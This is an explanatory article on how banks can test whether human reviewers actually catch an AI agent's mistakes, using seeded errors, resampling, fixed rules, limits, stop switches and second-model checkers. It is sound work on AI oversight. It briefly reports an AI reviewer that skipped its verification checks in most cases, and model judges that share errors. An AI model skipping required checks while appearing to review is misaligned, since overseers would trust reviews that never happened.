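The customer again gives her new address, reports the $240 payment and asks about the overdraft fee. The AI makes the same three mistakes. The times and limits below are illustrative.

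| Proposal | What runs alone | What waits | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New address | A pause on posting bank cards | The change of address | The old address stays, and an employee phones her after two days |
| Follow-up email | Nothing | The whole email | A backup reviewer gets it the next morning |
| Dispute ticket | Opening the ticket in the disputes queue | Closing it or moving it to another team | It stays with the disputes team |

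All three proposals appear together as soon as she hangs up, while the employee still remembers the conversation. The software automatically saves the AI's notes of the call, labeled as unreviewed. It leaves out the new address so that a colleague can't copy 481 from the notes into the record.

The employee sees the customer's old address and a box for the new house number. He plays a four-second audio clip and types 418. The software then shows him that the AI had 481, so he listens again and confirms 418. The bank texts the full new address to the mobile number it has had on file for three years and asks the customer to reply "yes" or "no".

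When she replies "yes", the software updates the record and ends the pause on posting cards. The pause doesn't need approval because it is easy to lift and protects her in the meantime, although it could delay a card she needs. If she asks for a replacement before she has replied, a second employee listens to the recording from the beginning.

Before the AI's category for the ticket appears, the employee sees the question "Did the customer say she didn't authorise a payment?" and clicks "yes". The ticket then opens in the disputes queue, showing the date of her call and the bank's 17 August deadline to give her an answer or a provisional credit.

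If the customer leaves without answering, the software searches the transcript for phrases such as "I didn't make that payment" and, if it finds one, opens a ticket in the disputes team's queue. It follows this fixed bank rule even though the AI proposed classifying the dispute as a general enquiry. This exception to the advice against acting on silence is justified because waiting is more dangerous. The rule will sometimes send the team an ordinary question, which takes them a minute or two to handle. Only someone on that team can close the ticket or move it elsewhere.

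The draft email appears beside the dispute and the fee, with a note that the fee might be connected to the unauthorised payment. The software highlights the sentence that promises a refund and shows the question "Did anyone offer to refund this fee?" above a recording of the part of the call about the fee. The employee listens for 20 seconds and answers "no".

He replaces the promise with the bank's standard wording, which says the bank will refund the fee if it finds that an unauthorised payment caused the charge. He then reads the rest of the draft, including the recipient's address and any attachments, and approves it. The email goes out only with his approval, after a ten-minute delay in which he can recall it.

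A mistake is still most likely to get through in the email. The software finds risky sentences by looking for amounts of money and words such as "refund" or "waive", so it would miss "we'll make this right", and the employee would have to notice that himself.

This might take him about 90 seconds: 20 for the address, five for the ticket and a little over a minute for the email. Skimming the three original proposals for 30 seconds each would have taken just as long, and he could easily have approved all three mistakes.

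## How can a bank tell whether its reviewers catch errors?

After a bank redesigns its approval step, it still has to check whether reviewers catch more mistakes. The approval rate (the share of proposals that reviewers accept unchanged) is the easiest figure to get because the software already counts the clicks, but it is a poor measure of how well reviewers catch mistakes.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, and four reviewers each go through all 1,000.

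| Reviewer | Wrong proposals caught, out of 20 | Correct proposals rejected, out of 980 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20 | 0 | 98% |
| Misses half the errors | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Rejects every 50th proposal unread | 0.4 on average | 19.6 on average | 98% |

The reviewer in the last row has the same approval rate as the perfect one. In general, where *e* is the share of proposals that are wrong, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the share of correct proposals that the reviewer rejects or changes:

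Approval rate = 1 − e·d − (1 − e)·f

The bank knows only the left side of this equation. If approvals rise from 97% to 99% over a year, the AI may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading. An approval rate of 100% over thousands of proposals is still worth investigating, as the Financial Stability Board advises, because some of those proposals were almost certainly wrong.

### Time, edits and opened recordings

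The time a reviewer spends on a decision is most informative when it is very short, as in the earlier example of an address approved after four seconds. A long time is much less informative, since he may have left the proposal open while doing something else. An average can also hide very short reviews. A reviewer who spends two seconds on half his proposals and 58 seconds on the rest averages 30 seconds, which looks adequate.

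Review times can mislead if they include time spent waiting in a queue. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. These changes suggest that the reviewers became less careful, but recorded review times also rose. The study timed each review from when the agent submitted the code, so the increase may only reflect a longer wait before the review began. A bank should time each review from when the proposal opens on the reviewer's screen.

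To measure how often reviewers edit proposals, the bank has to keep the AI's original drafts. Axon, which sells software that drafts police reports from body-camera recordings, doesn't keep them. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, quotes an Axon executive who said this was by design, to avoid "disclosure headaches" for customers. The digital-rights group EFF points out that nobody can check whether officers edit the drafts or rubber-stamp them without knowing which parts the AI wrote. A bank that keeps the drafts should count changes to addresses, amounts and promises separately, because a change from "Dear" to "Hello" could be mistaken for a sign of careful review.

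If a manager sets a minimum rejection rate, reviewers can meet it by rejecting correct proposals. Honest reviewers also reject some correct proposals by mistake. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors but also disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, a reviewer who checked 1,000 proposals, 20 of them wrong, would catch about nine errors and challenge 98 correct proposals.

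A log of who played the recording has a similar weakness, because the audio can run while the reviewer reads something else. But the bank can still use the log to find a reviewer who approved 200 address changes without ever playing a recording.

Errors discovered later are at least real ones, but many errors take months to discover or are never found. A customer whose dispute went to the wrong team may complain, but one who received a refund by mistake probably won't. Complaints could also fall because the bank has made it harder to complain.

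Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted by American Banker, suggests asking reviewers how confident they are before and after they check the AI's work. The worrying reviewers are those with high confidence and low accuracy. To measure accuracy, the bank needs proposals for which it already knows the right answer.

### When may a bank say that a person approved the action?

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a September 2026 working draft by Mike Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, proposes combining these routine measures with direct tests of reviewers. Hsu formerly led the OCC as acting comptroller. The non-profit MLCommons sponsors the proposal.

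Under it, a bank would write a profile for each agent it uses, stating how autonomous the agent is, where it works, what it may do and which controls contain it. Autonomy runs from T0 to T4, a different scale from Mills's five levels. At T2, a person approves every material action and sees which specific record or account it will affect. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a hazard the bank has defined.

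An approve button isn't enough to put an agent at T2. Hsu and colleagues ask for evidence of:

- how long reviewers take to approve
- how often they edit and reject proposals
- whether the screen shows the affected record and the consequences of the action
- how good the reviews are in a sample
- whether reviewers catch deliberately wrong proposals.

If the evidence shows that reviewers approve by reflex, the bank has to classify the agent as T3, regardless of its settings, because the agent is in effect acting by itself. Whether a decision is "solely" automated under the GDPR also depends on who decides in practice.

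T3 may even be too generous. An agent at that tier is supposed to ask for help when it needs it, but a bank that relied on its approval step may never have built that in. Some of these agents might fit better under the paper's separate "unprofiled" status, which is for agents whose limits or fallback nobody has specified.

Suppose a bank's policy requires human approval for every message to a customer. If its reviewers approve follow-up emails without checking them, the bank is breaking its own policy, even though every email has an approval in the log. The bank can't rely on a supplier's certificate to show that its reviewers check the emails, because that evidence has to come from the approval logs of its own deployment.

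Hsu and colleagues don't say how many seconds or rejections are enough, and they accept that the indicators need calibration and testing in the field. Few rejections can also mean that the AI is accurate, so logs alone often won't show whether reviewers catch errors. A bank will have to rely mainly on the tests with wrong proposals.

### Planting a wrong proposal

A *seeded error* is a deliberately wrong proposal that the bank puts in the review queue to see whether the reviewer catches it. The bank blocks the proposal from taking effect even if the reviewer approves it.

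The bank can make a realistic test error by taking a real proposal, confirming the right answer from the recording, and changing one detail, such as turning 418 into 481 in an address or adding a promise of a refund to an email. Reviewers can then catch the mistake the same way they would catch a real one.

A planted error is a poor test if a reviewer can spot it without checking the source. Axon's software for police reports has an option that inserts silly sentences into a draft, such as a mention of a flying squirrel. The officer has to delete them before filing, according to the Denver newspaper Westword (2025). An officer can do this without comparing the report with the video, so the test shows only that he read the report. Stanley quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that most agencies declined even this option.

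The bank also needs to plant a suitable mix of small and large errors. Experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of planted errors when the AI's rating was wrong by two points, 41% when wrong by three and 55% when wrong by four. A bank could therefore raise its measured detection rate just by planting more obvious mistakes, so it should keep the difficulty steady to compare one month with the next.

Some of the errors should be omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. Seven errors were missed by every system, and Litvak had created all seven by removing information rather than inserting a mistake. A human reviewer can easily overlook a missing item too. A bank could delete one of the three proposals from a call and see whether the reviewer notices.

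The software gives each test proposal a hidden mark, and the program that carries out approved actions rejects anything with that mark. The block has to work whether the reviewer clicks "approve", clicks "accept all" or lets the deadline pass, and it has to cover side effects, such as an automatic text to the customer. Afterwards, the original proposal must go back in the queue for a real review so that the customer's address still gets changed if the reviewer approves it.

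Next the bank chooses how many errors to plant. If a reviewer handles 300 proposals a day, planting three errors a day gives 60 in a month of 20 working days. At three minutes each, they take him three hours to review. The bank should separately count any he never opens, because they measure whether he keeps up with the queue rather than whether he recognises mistakes.

A reviewer's score should depend on what he does, not just what he notices. The experts in *EduPanel* often recognised a bad AI rating without changing their own. A reviewer who notices the promised refund but approves the email anyway has not protected the customer or the bank.

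Finally, the software immediately shows him the result and the evidence he missed. If he reports a suspicious proposal and learns that it wasn't a test, he still has to investigate it, because it may be a real mistake.

### What does 45 out of 60 mean?

Suppose the reviewer catches 45 of the 60 seeded errors. His measured detection rate is 75%, but he might have done better or worse with another 60. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where *p* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of tests and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

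Interval = [p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With *p* = 0.75 and *n* = 60, this gives about 63% to 84%. More tests narrow the range, but slowly.

| Caught | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| 45 of 60 | 75% | 63% to 84% |
| 180 of 240 | 75% | 69% to 80% |
| 750 of 1,000 | 75% | 72% to 78% |

In the same month the reviewer handles 6,000 real proposals. If 2% are wrong, that is 120 errors, and at a detection rate of 75% he misses 30. Given the interval around that rate, the number missed could be anywhere from 19 to 45. The bank should decide beforehand how many missed errors it can accept, because after seeing the result it will be tempted to call any number good enough.

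Comparing reviewers takes even more data. If one catches 45 of 60 errors (75%) and another catches 39 (65%), the gap of ten percentage points has a margin of error of about 16 points either way, so luck could easily explain it. If a bank gives 60 tests each to 20 reviewers who all have a true detection rate of 75%, the lowest score will typically be around 65% and the highest around 85%. Those differences are due to chance, so they wouldn't justify disciplining the lowest scorer or promoting the highest.

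These intervals cover only the luck of the draw. They don't allow for seeded errors that are easier to catch than real ones.

### Test images at airports

Airports have used seeded errors for many years. In *threat image projection*, software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-rays of some passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. Screeners press a button if they suspect something and learn at once whether it was a test. If it was, they examine the bag again without the added image.

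The best evidence comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, which analysed 1.2 million test images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the screeners' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the test images had nearly 1.5 times the odds of catching the real item.

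However, the scores overstated how well screeners did on real items. They caught 79% of those and a larger share of the test images. Part of the reason may be that some test images look fake. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners at one airport rate 600 images. The ratings implied that 34% of the airport's test images had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A bank whose reviewers catch 75% of seeded errors should likewise assume that they probably catch a smaller share of real ones.

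Buser and colleagues also calculated how many tests it takes to tell screeners apart. They measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. On average, reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 125 tests per person, 0.8 took 214 and 0.9 took 481. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the individual. At three tests per working day, a bank reviewer would need more than three months to complete 214, though bank work could require a quite different number.

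Reviewers' accuracy becomes harder to measure as it improves. As the airport's average score rose past 90%, the number of tests needed for a reliability of 0.7 increased from 93 to 189, because most screeners were now scoring close to the maximum. The remedy is to replace the easiest images.

Testing may also improve detection directly, because reviewers who see mistakes more often expect them more. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters on a screen. In one experiment, adding extra trials that contained a target raised detection in the ordinary trials from 68.7% to 74.4%. The gain was mainly for the letter that appeared most often in the extra trials. In another experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that never appeared in them. If a bank seeds only wrong house numbers, its reviewers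 may therefore get better at catching those without getting better at catching false promises.

A quarter of the trials in those experiments were extra ones. A bank could add a far lower share to its queue, so the effect on its staff would probably be smaller.

American clinical laboratories must take a similar test, processing samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). The paper recommends seeded flaws for AI developers, which have tested their automated monitors this way but have not published a comparable test of the people behind the monitors. It also warns that people behave differently when they suspect a test, which is another reason to expect scores to overstate how well reviewers catch errors.

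### Checking a random sample again

Seeded errors show how well reviewers catch the mistakes a bank has thought of. To find other mistakes, the bank can draw a random sample of approved proposals and have a second person check each one against the recording without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

Suppose the reviewer has caught 60 real errors among the month's 6,000 proposals and approved the other 5,940. A colleague rechecks 300 of those and finds three missed errors, or 1%. That suggests the reviewer missed about 59 errors and caught 60 out of 119, a detection rate of 50%. But finding three in 300 is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from 0.3% to 2.9%, which would put the detection rate between 26% and 75%. At three minutes per proposal, rechecking takes 15 hours, five times as long as the 60 seeded tests, and the resulting estimate is much less precise.

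Having a colleague recheck approved proposals is still worthwhile because it can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. For example, if the colleague finds that the AI has been filing disputes as general enquiries, the bank can add that mistake to the errors it plants in its tests. The bank should also recheck some rejected proposals to see how often reviewers reject good ones.

Using an AI for the second check would be cheaper, but it may skip checks just as a person might. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that checked drafts for wrong figures and could look up the source data. When the researchers told it that 2% of drafts contained an error, it checked nothing in three out of four cases. With nine lookups, it caught every planted error. A bank that uses AI this way should therefore require it to consult the source every time.

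In *Human review*, part of its guidance on AI, the ICO expects organisations to document how they sample, how large the samples are and how much error they will tolerate. It also expects them to have a way to re-review decisions if a reviewer proves unreliable. It lists "mystery shopping" as an optional measure, which uses deliberately misleading information to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful.

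### Fairness to the people tested

Employees may reasonably resent an employer that plants mistakes to test them. Hsu and colleagues say such testing needs labour protections and safeguards against using it to punish people. The bank should at least tell reviewers that it plants errors, what it records and what can happen as a result, but it needn't say which proposals are tests. The airport screeners knew that some images were tests, and their scores still predicted who would find real weapons.

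Coney recommends sharing results anonymously with the whole team. Team results are also more reliable than individual ones. If ten reviewers take six tests each, the bank gets a usable figure for the team but learns almost nothing about any one reviewer.

When a bank judges individual reviewers, it should give them tests of similar difficulty and wait until it has enough results. In the European Union, screeners whose scores fall below a set level have to take more training, and at many airports they must also pass a test before they return to the X-ray machine. Some airports also reward or penalise staff for their scores. A bank that did this would encourage reviewers to reject anything slightly odd, so it could also plant correct proposals that look unusual and count how many the reviewers reject.

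Before blaming a reviewer for missing an error, the bank should have a careful colleague check the same proposal on the same screen, with no time limit. If the colleague can't find the error either, the problem is the screen.

### What to do when the detection rate is low

An overall rate can hide where the problem is. The 45 catches out of 60 might break down like this:

| Type of seeded error | Caught |
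|---|---|
| False promise in an email | 18 of 20 |
| Wrong ticket category | 17 of 20 |
| Wrong house number | 10 of 20 |

Twenty tests of each type is a small sample, but a gap between 18 and 10 is unlikely to be luck. This reviewer reads carefully but doesn't listen to the recordings, perhaps because the button is hard to find or he has no time. Telling him to concentrate wouldn't fix either problem. The bank could have him type the house number from the audio, then plant another 20 wrong addresses to see whether he catches more of them. If his scores fall late in the afternoon for every type of error, he probably has too many proposals to review.

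While it waits for the new results, the bank should hold further address changes or have someone confirm them with the customer. It should also recheck the changes that reviewers have already approved, starting with those for customers who are due a new card. The ICO suggests agreeing in advance on a fallback, such as manual processing, and on how long to use it while developers fix the system.

If the rate stays low after the bank improves the screen and reduces the workload, the bank should stop telling its board and examiners that a person approves these actions. Under Hsu and colleagues' proposal, the agent would move to T3, and the bank would have to decide whether it would have let an agent with that much autonomy change customers' addresses.

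## When do other controls work better than human approval?

If a bank's reviewers keep missing errors planted to test them, the bank can spend the review money on other controls instead. Most of these controls catch a narrower range of mistakes than an attentive person would, but fatigue doesn't make them less reliable.

### What routine approval costs

Human oversight makes up 70–75% of the variable cost of running an AI agent for a customer service task in banking, and the language model makes up 20–25%, according to McKinsey's 2026 guide *Where AI agents pay off*.

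McKinsey doesn't give a sample or method for this estimate, or the share of customer service actions that people check. The estimate also leaves out fixed costs such as infrastructure and maintenance. When an agent signs up new customers instead, McKinsey expects experts to review 10–20% of its runs. A bank that has someone approve every action might spend an even larger share on oversight, although its reviewers would probably earn less than risk experts.

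A large share isn't necessarily wasteful, since any human work looks expensive beside a cheap model. The bank should compare the cost of reviewing with the harm it prevents. If a review takes time *c*, a share *e* of proposals are wrong and reviewers have a detection rate of *d*, then:

Staff time per mistake caught = c / (e·d)

Under the earlier illustrative figures for skimming (30 seconds per item, 2% of items wrong, 20% of mistakes detected), reviewers spend about two hours for each mistake they catch. If a typical mistake in an internal note does less harm than losing two hours of staff time, reviewers shouldn't skim the notes.

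### Who takes the blame

Approval can also leave the wrong person responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, even if that person had limited control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off the emergency cooling pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank. The operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full, so they misjudged it. A clogged pipe had also been causing trouble for weeks, but managers had chosen to keep the reactor running. Within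 two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

An employee who approves the wrong house number on a screen without a recording is in a similar position. The log contains his name and the time he clicked, but probably not the name of whoever designed the screen or decided that he should review 300 proposals a day.

Green (2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argues that people can't do the checking these policies expect, so the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can adopt a questionable tool because an employee will supposedly catch its mistakes, and the agency and its supplier can then avoid responsibility for any harm it causes.

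Green would require an agency to first justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency would need democratic approval before adopting the algorithm. A bank could easily copy the first step by testing its reviewers with seeded errors before launch. Its board or supervisor would have to handle the review and approval, since the public doesn't vote on a bank's software.

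These are good arguments against using approval as an excuse, but they don't show that customers are safer without it. If a bank removes its reviewers and adds nothing else, the mistakes the reviewers used to catch will take effect along with the ones they missed.

### What fixed rules can check

Software can compare a proposal with information the bank already has. For example, a fixed rule can reject a change of address to number 481 before anyone sees it if the postal service's address list has no 481 on the customer's street. The rule won't catch a wrong number that does exist on that street. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes a similar check for online shops, which blocks an agent from cancelling an order if the request conflicts with records the agent has already retrieved.

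*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested fixed rules in a simulated airline's customer service. The airline's software carried out any properly formatted request, even if company policy forbade it. In 78% of the tasks that a small, older model failed, it left a wrong record without triggering an error message. Adding four rules that checked each change before the software made it raised the model's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. The newer GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers didn't repeat that test.

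Nearly all of the smaller model's gain came from one rule, which blocked cancellations the policy didn't allow. All 161 of that rule's interventions were correct, compared with only 5% of another rule's. A bank has to test each rule separately, because a good overall result can hide a rule that mostly blocks correct work.

The bank also has to decide what happens if a rule stops working. Reddy and colleagues let the action go ahead, so that a broken rule doesn't block correct work. For a change of address, holding the proposed change would be safer.

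Rules work poorly when the answer depends on what someone said. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) found that this was true of about two thirds of the requirements in the same airline test, such as the requirement that the customer explicitly confirm a booking. A rule that sees only the fields can't check these requirements. In the case of the promised refund, it can confirm that the bank charged the fee but not that an employee offered to return it.

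Rules that control access have a similar gap. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026) describes a simulated utility company's phone line on which the AI can't access an account until the caller passes an identity check. The check prevents the AI from retrieving a stranger's data, but the AI can still invent an account balance.

### Limits and stop switches

A limit on the amount, number or rate of an agent's actions reduces the harm it can do before someone notices, though it doesn't identify which actions are wrong. In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, warns that an agent may take a bad action and then a thousand more in 20 seconds. Citigroup's trader took 14 minutes to cancel his mistaken order. At the speed Meghji describes, an agent could take 42,000 actions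 in that time, but a limit of 60 an hour would hold it to 14.

Limits can also catch combinations of actions that look harmless one by one. A bank could require approval whenever an agent proposes a second change to the same customer's contact details within a week. It would need to cap the daily total of refunds as well as the size of each one, because an agent limited to $50 per refund could otherwise pay $50 ten times. These limits wouldn't stop an agent from entering one wrong house number, and they could delay correct work on a busy day.

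A stop switch lets the bank turn the agent off. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes after accidentally reactivating an old program. That is nearly $10 million a minute, so a stop switch is of limited use if staff take half an hour to find it.

American Banker's headline overstates how many banks lack a stop switch. In the Wolters Kluwer survey described earlier, 34% of banking professionals chose stop-switch procedures as the area where their bank was least prepared, and another 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. Some of the 34% may work at banks that have a switch but no good plan for using it.

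Meghji says most institutions haven't defined abnormal behaviour for their AI, so nobody would know when to stop it. He recommends slowing the agent down, then restricting it, then requiring human approval, and only then stopping it. Turning it off without a fallback can disrupt customers. Sumeet Chabria, a former Bank of America technology executive, says a bank should rehearse stopping the agent, including who has the authority to do it, what triggers the decision, and who informs customers and the regulator.

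Human approval is a temporary measure in Meghji's sequence. It would work only if the bank still had enough employees who knew how to check the AI's actions.

### Reversing a change after the customer objects

Some actions can safely take effect before anyone checks them, as long as the bank can undo them in time. *Parallax* (2026) describes a security design for AI agents that saves a copy of a record before each change so that the system can restore it. The system can't recall a sent email, so the paper recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect the outside world.

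Actions that are easy to reverse may be common. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorted 536 software tools that agents can use by how easily someone can reverse their effects. It put 333 in the lowest-risk class and 115 in the highest. These are draft judgments made with AI assistance, so they give only a rough idea of how often undoing works.

If the bank sends the customer a notice showing the new value, she can report a mistake. This works for a change to her marketing preferences, because a mistake does little harm even if she corrects it a week later. For a change of address, the bank should wait for her to confirm it, as in the redesigned phone call.

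### Checking a sample afterwards

Reviewing a random sample costs much less than approving everything, and is especially good at finding mistakes that an AI repeats. If a mistake affects a share *s* of actions, and a careful checker recognises it with probability *d*, the chance of finding it at least once in a sample of *n* is:

Chance of finding the mistake = 1 − (1 − s·d)ⁿ

Suppose an agent takes 6,000 actions a month, and an employee checks 300 of them and recognises 90% of the mistakes he sees. He has a 93% chance of catching at least one instance of a mistake that affects 1% of actions, but only a 24% chance if it affects 0.1%. The 300 checks take 15 hours, as before, while checking all 6,000 actions as carefully would take 300 hours.

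Checking a sample of the agent's actions can reveal unexpected mistakes, but the customer may already have been harmed by then, and a serious mistake that happens only once will probably not be in the sample. The bank also has to sample again whenever it changes the agent. The Financial Stability Board's final report, quoted by PYMNTS, warns that agents' actions and capabilities can change when they get new tools or prompts.

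### A second AI model as the checker

A second model can read the whole conversation, which a fixed rule can't. Kang and colleagues had a second model check every change before it took effect in the simulated airline. They tested 24 requests that the agent should refuse, each four times. Without the checker, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each refused 18 of the 24 consistently, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 23. With the checker, all three refused all 24.

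The AI checker didn't make the agents worse at the 26 tasks that required a legitimate change, but the agents remained unreliable. GPT-5.4 consistently completed only five of those tasks, with or without the checker. By comparison, a set of fixed rules cut Claude's score on them from 13 to five. The checker needed to see the conversation to allow legitimate changes. When the researchers hid it from a simpler version of the checker, none of the 104 attempts at a legitimate change succeeded.

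The checker and the agent were the same model, so a bank may not need a different model to benefit from a second check. But this checker had an accurate text of the conversation. At a bank, it would read 481 in the faulty transcript and approve the action.

Buying the second model from another company may help less than a bank expects. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies made them. Models used as judges also overrated weaker models, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too.

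Adding more models doesn't solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. The number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth depends on the average correlation between their errors, *ρ*:

Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

With a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

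Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two models were each wrong in 8% of cases and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in 0.64% of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong in about 4.9%, so the second model would miss about 60% of the first one's mistakes.

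*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even a different kind of AI judge made some of the same errors as language models. The benchmark's own answer may be debatable in some of these cases, and choosing between responses, as the judges did, is different from checking an address. Still, a bank shouldn't treat agreement between two models as two independent approvals.

Giving the second model different evidence would probably help more than choosing one from a different supplier. It could work from the recording, using separate transcription software, without seeing the first model's proposal. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared mistakes on a small set of examples with trusted answers. A bank could use its seeded errors and real mistakes the first model has made. It should count how many of these the second model catches, because a model can be accurate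 overall and still miss the same mistakes as the first.

### What people can still do better

Someone has to answer to the customer and be able to change the system. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that a human checkpoint may be necessary for accountability even if it rarely changes anything, but that the bank should be able to explain which risk the checkpoint controls. Elish's argument suggests that the responsible person should be the manager who sets the agent's permissions and the reviewers' workload, rather than the employee who clicks "approve". The law may also require a person to be involved in some decisions.

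People can notice things that never enter the bank's data. An employee on the phone may hear someone telling the customer what to say, which even a complete transcript of the customer's words could miss. Green criticizes oversight policies but accepts that human judgment can add context and that some staff have overridden algorithms' errors.

A rule that works well in most cases can also be dangerous in unusual ones. Suppose a customer has left a violent partner who still lives at her old address. If the bank automatically mails a notice there with her new address, he will learn where she lives. An employee who knows her situation can stop the notice if the software allows it.

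The evidence on what customers want is weaker. McKinsey's *Banking's agentic AI opportunity* predicts that consumers will most likely use AI agents for some financial matters but still value interactions with banks. This is only a forecast, and it concerns contact with the bank. A customer who wants to speak to a person may not care whether an employee she never meets approved her ticket.

Banks can lose that contact by cutting staff too quickly. McKinsey's *The AI-powered bank* warns that rapid layoffs can damage service so badly that companies have to bring people back. It describes a hypothetical bot that handles 90% of disputes without an employee, but customers call again three days later because the bot hasn't solved their problem.

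Human approval can achieve more when it covers a rule instead of a single action, because an analyst can spend an hour on a rule that will apply to millions of payments. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes a large bank whose agent proposes rules for detecting fraud. The bank's systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day, far too many for people to check, but analysts approve each new rule before it takes effect. Fraud losses fell by over 20% in a year, though it isn't clear how much of that was due to the agent.

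### A call note and a change of address

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) proposes that when the evidence for an action looks weak, the system should monitor the action if it is reversible and escalate it if it isn't. For example, given equally weak evidence, the system would monitor an internal call note but escalate a change of address.

Suppose the AI prepares 1,000 notes and 1,000 addresses, and 2% of each are wrong. As before, skimming takes 30 seconds and catches 20% of mistakes, while a careful check of a note takes three minutes and catches 90%. An employee can check an address by typing the house number from the recording, which takes 20 seconds and also catches 90%. The bank can instead text customers to confirm their address and spend three minutes phoning each of the 30% who don't reply. Assume customers notice 90% of wrong addresses, whether by text or by phone.

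| Action | Control | Staff time | Mistakes caught, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call note | Skim every note | 8.3 hours | 4 |
| Call note | Check every note carefully | 50 hours | 18 |
| Call note | Check a random 50 carefully | 2.5 hours | 0.9 |
| Change of address | Skim every change | 8.3 hours | 4 |
| Change of address | Type the number from the recording | 5.6 hours | 18 |
| Change of address | Ask the customer | 15 hours | 18 |
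| Change of address | Type the number, then ask the customer | 20.6 hours | 19.8 |

Checking a sample is the best choice for the notes, even though it leaves about 19 mistakes in place. Checking every note carefully takes nearly three hours per mistake caught, and most mistakes in a note do too little harm to justify that time. This assumes the bank has limited the harm a wrong note can do. As in the redesigned phone call, the software labels the notes as unreviewed and leaves out new addresses. It should also leave out promises of money. If a note can start an automatic step, such as closing a dispute, the bank should treat that step as a separate action with its own control.

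For the address, typing the number takes only about 19 minutes per mistake caught. An address is a single fact that the customer states at one point in the call, while a note may summarise ten minutes of conversation. Here a person's check is quick and effective, and skimming would take longer and catch far fewer mistakes.

Asking the customer as well adds 15 hours and catches only 1.8 more mistakes, which is about eight hours per mistake. But it also protects her against a caller who pretends to be her. Checking the recording would only confirm that the impostor said 481, while a text to her long-standing phone number lets her object. So the bank can justify both checks for an address that will receive her cards.

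The bank can add the automatic controls at little extra cost. The software rejects addresses that don't exist and limits how many changes the agent can propose in an hour. If the share of customers who reply "no" suddenly triples, the software stops the agent from proposing address changes, and employees go back to entering them during the call.
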